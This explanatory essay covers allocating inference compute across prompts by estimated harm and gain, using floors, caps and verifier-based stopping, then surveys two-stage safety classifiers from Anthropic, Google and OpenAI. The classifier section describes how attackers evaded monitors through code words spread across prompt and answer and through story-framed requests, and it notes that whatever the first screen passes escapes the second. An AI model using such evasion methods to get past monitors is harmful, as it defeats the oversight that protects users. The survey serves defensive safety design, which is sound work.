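An error in an estimate doesn't affect a rule that doesn't use it. The reward-gain rule does best when the harm weight is wrong, and the harm-only rule does best when the success rate is wrong. The rule that multiplies harm by gain uses both estimates, so an error in either can make it allocate compute badly. The guaranteed minimum recovers 9.8 points when the harm weight is wrong and 3.3 when the success rate is wrong.

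That protection is worth 5.3 points only if the mistakes are likely enough. A floor of five reduces expected harm only if the chance of a wrong weight is above 5.3/(5.3 + 9.8), or about 35%. For a wrong success rate, the threshold is 62%. Both thresholds are lower for smaller floors.

| Floor | Harm-weighted failures if the estimates are correct | If the summary's weight is really 50 | Chance of that mistake needed to justify the floor |
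|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0 | 103.1 | – |
| 2 | 59.9 | 99.6 | 20% |
| 3 | 61.1 | 96.8 | 25% |
| 5 | 64.4 | 93.3 | 35% |
| 8 | 72.1 | 93.2 | 57% |
| 10 (equal division) | 79.8 | 96.9 | 77% |

Guaranteeing every prompt a second sample worsens the result by less than one point because the dose question already has so many samples. Raising the minimum from five samples to eight worsens it by almost eight points when the estimates are correct and hardly helps when the weight is wrong. In AdaBoN, Raman and colleagues guarantee each prompt 75% of an equal share, which would be seven or eight samples here. They need that many to estimate the gains, but this example assumes the operator already knows them.

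The software experiment by He and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often a harm predictor misses a severe task. The predictor left 216 of the 300 tasks out of its top class. By the main reference labels, only five of those 216, or 2.3%, were severe, which is too few to justify even a floor of two in this example. But DeepSeek's model rated about 164 of the 300 tasks as severe. If those ratings were right, at least 80 of the 216 were severe, or 37%, which is just enough to justify a floor of five. The harm-based case for a floor therefore depends largely on which severity ratings the operator trusts. An operator may also want a floor for fairness, so that nobody's answer depends entirely on an automatic estimate.

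### Caps and limits

A floor of five samples per prompt also limits how many samples any one prompt can get, but that limit rises with batch size, so whether to add a cap is a separate decision. With an average of ten samples per prompt, one prompt could get at most 25 of the 40 samples in a batch of four, and at most 505 of the 1,000 in a batch of 100.

Capping each prompt at half the budget in the small batch would change the harm-times-gain allocation to 6, 7, 20 and 7, and raise the harm-weighted total from 59.0 to 68.2. If the estimates are correct, the cap makes the result considerably worse. But suppose the dose question leaves out the mother's kidney test result, and its true success rate is therefore 0.1%. Without the cap, the operator wastes nearly all of the 37 samples given to that question and can expect 3.6 failures among the four prompts, compared with 2.6 with the cap.

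A cap also limits both the damage when a reward model overrates unsafe answers and the extra compute a user can get by inventing an emergency.

Some published methods already set both a minimum and a maximum on compute. Zhai and colleagues give every question between one and 16 samples, though they chose this range for accuracy and cost, not safety. A method by He and colleagues sets the maximum by predicted harm.

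An operator can also replace the weight of 50 with a limit on severe failures, as Abbas and colleagues propose. If each medical question may fail at most 20% of the time, the dose question needs 32 samples, since the chance that all 32 fail is 0.95³², or 0.194. The rare-drug question would need about 1,600, so it has to go to a pharmacist. The email and the summary get four each of the remaining eight samples. If the operator kept the weight of 50 and still sent the rare-drug question to a pharmacist, harm times gain would give the dose question 38 samples and the other two one each.

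| With the rare-drug question passed on | Email fails | Summary fails | Dose question fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 20% | 24% | 66% | 19% |
| Harm weight of 50 | 70% | 90% | 14% |

The limit helps the email and the summary considerably and hurts the dose question by a smaller amount, but a 20% failure rate would be unacceptably high for medical advice. A limit of 1% would require 90 samples, more than twice the budget, so the dose question would have to go to a pharmacist too. Strict limits are practical only if the operator has enough people to take the questions that cannot meet them, or is willing to leave those questions unanswered.

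### Estimating again after a failed attempt

Instead of allocating all 40 samples in advance, the operator can draw answers to the dose question one at a time and stop at the first acceptable one. This uses only 17 of the 37 samples on average, and the other 20 can go to the email and the summary without making the dose question any more likely to fail. The drawback is that the person asking about the dose might have to wait through 37 rounds. Drawing five at a time would reduce that to at most eight rounds but would waste a few samples.

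Failures also provide information, but not much when success is rare. Suppose the operator thinks the dose question is equally likely to have a success rate of 5% or 0.1%. Five failures lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%, and 25 failures lower it to 22%. A small floor therefore gives the operator little evidence about whether a hard prompt is worth continuing with.

A failed answer may help predict whether another attempt will succeed. He and colleagues had an automatic verifier score the first attempt at each software task without seeing the correct fix. Among tasks where that attempt failed, the score helped predict whether any of the next seven would succeed, with an AUC of 0.65. This means that, given one task that a later attempt solved and one that none did, the score ranked them correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

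That is good enough for ordering retries but too weak to justify abandoning a dangerous prompt. In the experiment, later attempts rescued about 27% of the tasks that failed at first. If the scores of rescued and unrescued tasks follow bell curves of equal width, an operator who retried only the half with the best scores would catch about two-thirds of the tasks that could be rescued and give up on the other third. That may be acceptable for an email, but for a question about a dose the operator should keep sampling answers up to the cap or pass the question to a person.

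He and colleagues also used an AI verifier to decide when to stop. This design combines all three ideas, since every task gets at least one attempt, predicted harm sets the maximum at two or eight attempts, and the verifier judges whether another attempt is needed. It matched the weighted loss of allowing eight attempts on every task and used 31% to 42% less compute. Maximums based on difficulty added little benefit beyond lowering the maximum for every task. In some tests, a DeepSeek model both decided when to stop and graded the results, so its errors could have made the method look better than it was, but the result held when Claude did the grading.

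The same idea saved even more compute in the live test on mathematics and finance questions. One policy called a stronger model only after a verifier had checked the first answer. It used the stronger model on 5% of tasks, compared with 23% when tasks were chosen at random, and both approaches reached 70% accuracy. The verifier policy had 11.5% lower weighted loss than random choice. Ranking by harm reduced weighted loss by more, but it called the stronger model nearly four times as often as the verifier policy.

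### Two-stage safety checks

AI companies already combine a guaranteed minimum with extra compute for suspicious cases, but mostly for checking answers, not generating them. A check that uses little compute runs on all traffic, and one that uses more runs on whatever the first check flags.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers look for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company trains them on examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation added 23.7% to compute costs, and the new one adds roughly 1%.

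In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe how they reduced the compute their classifiers use. The older system checked prompts and answers separately, so attackers could disguise a dangerous answer with code words that made sense only alongside the prompt. A single classifier that read both together was harder to fool but used 50% more compute. The researchers then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which used about a third as much compute per exchange and passed on about 10% of traffic. Together, the two use about 43% as much compute as the larger classifier would if it read everything (1/3 + 0.1). The smaller one accounts for more than three-quarters of that because it reads every exchange.

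The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the language model already computes while writing its answer. In one example, a probe needs about 20,000 times fewer operations per token than a small separate classifier. The probe in the final version forwarded about 5.5% of traffic.

| System | Compute compared with the older system | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
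|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, prompt and answer checked separately | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The system saves a lot of compute, but not all of the savings come from having two stages. A newer, better engineered version of the larger classifier cut compute to a third by itself. The figures for weaknesses are also uncertain. Testers found only one weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts, but at the older system's rate they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

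A second detector helps most if its errors are independent of the first one's. Cunningham and colleagues found some support for pairing different kinds of detector. On attack attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, and the probe and a classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone.

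Google DeepMind uses probes to look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a design that accepts the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and sends the prompts in between to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report a lower error rate than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, presumably with fewer prompts sent on. The error bars are wide, so the ranking is uncertain.

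Anthropic's system uses its more compute-intensive check on exchanges that look harmful, which resembles a harm rule. Google's uses its own on exchanges where the probe's result is uncertain and a second opinion is most likely to change the decision, which is closer to a gain rule. In both systems, the stronger classifier checks only what the weaker one flags, a weakness that *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, points out in such systems generally. When attackers disguised their requests as part of a story, the probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for most of their tests missed 42% of them at its normal threshold, while Flash missed 21%. Any requests that the probe passes with high confidence never reach Flash. The quality of the minimum check therefore matters more than the little compute it uses might suggest.

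OpenAI uses much more compute for the second stage. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that small, fast classifiers pick out content about subjects such as biology and self-harm, and a reasoning model then checks that content against detailed policies. This reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some launches. The figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 1%, because OpenAI's reasoning model covers more kinds of harm and also checks images and video as they are generated. OpenAI often starts a new model with stricter policies and more checking, then adjusts both as it learns the risks, much as a burn-in delays adaptation in a trial.

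These compute figures do not apply to drawing more answers. If an operator drew nine extra answers for each of the 5.5% of exchanges that Anthropic's probe flags, total compute would rise by about half, assuming those exchanges were of average length. The screens are designed to detect misuse, so they would not flag an honest question about a mother's tablets even if the answer contained the wrong dose. To catch such errors, an operator would have to train a probe on harmful medical mistakes.

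Two stages also make false alarms less disruptive, because a mistaken flag from the first check usually leads only to a second check that the user never notices. A flag on Claude Fable 5 was more disruptive because it switched the user to a less capable model. But Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August 2026, and the new version cut such switches by about 85% in the company's tests.

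A guaranteed minimum also has to hold when the servers are busy. Abbas and colleagues warn that a system near its resource limit may switch off a verifier or cut the text the model can see. The operator therefore needs to reserve enough capacity for the minimum at peak times before it allocates the rest according to estimated harm or gain.
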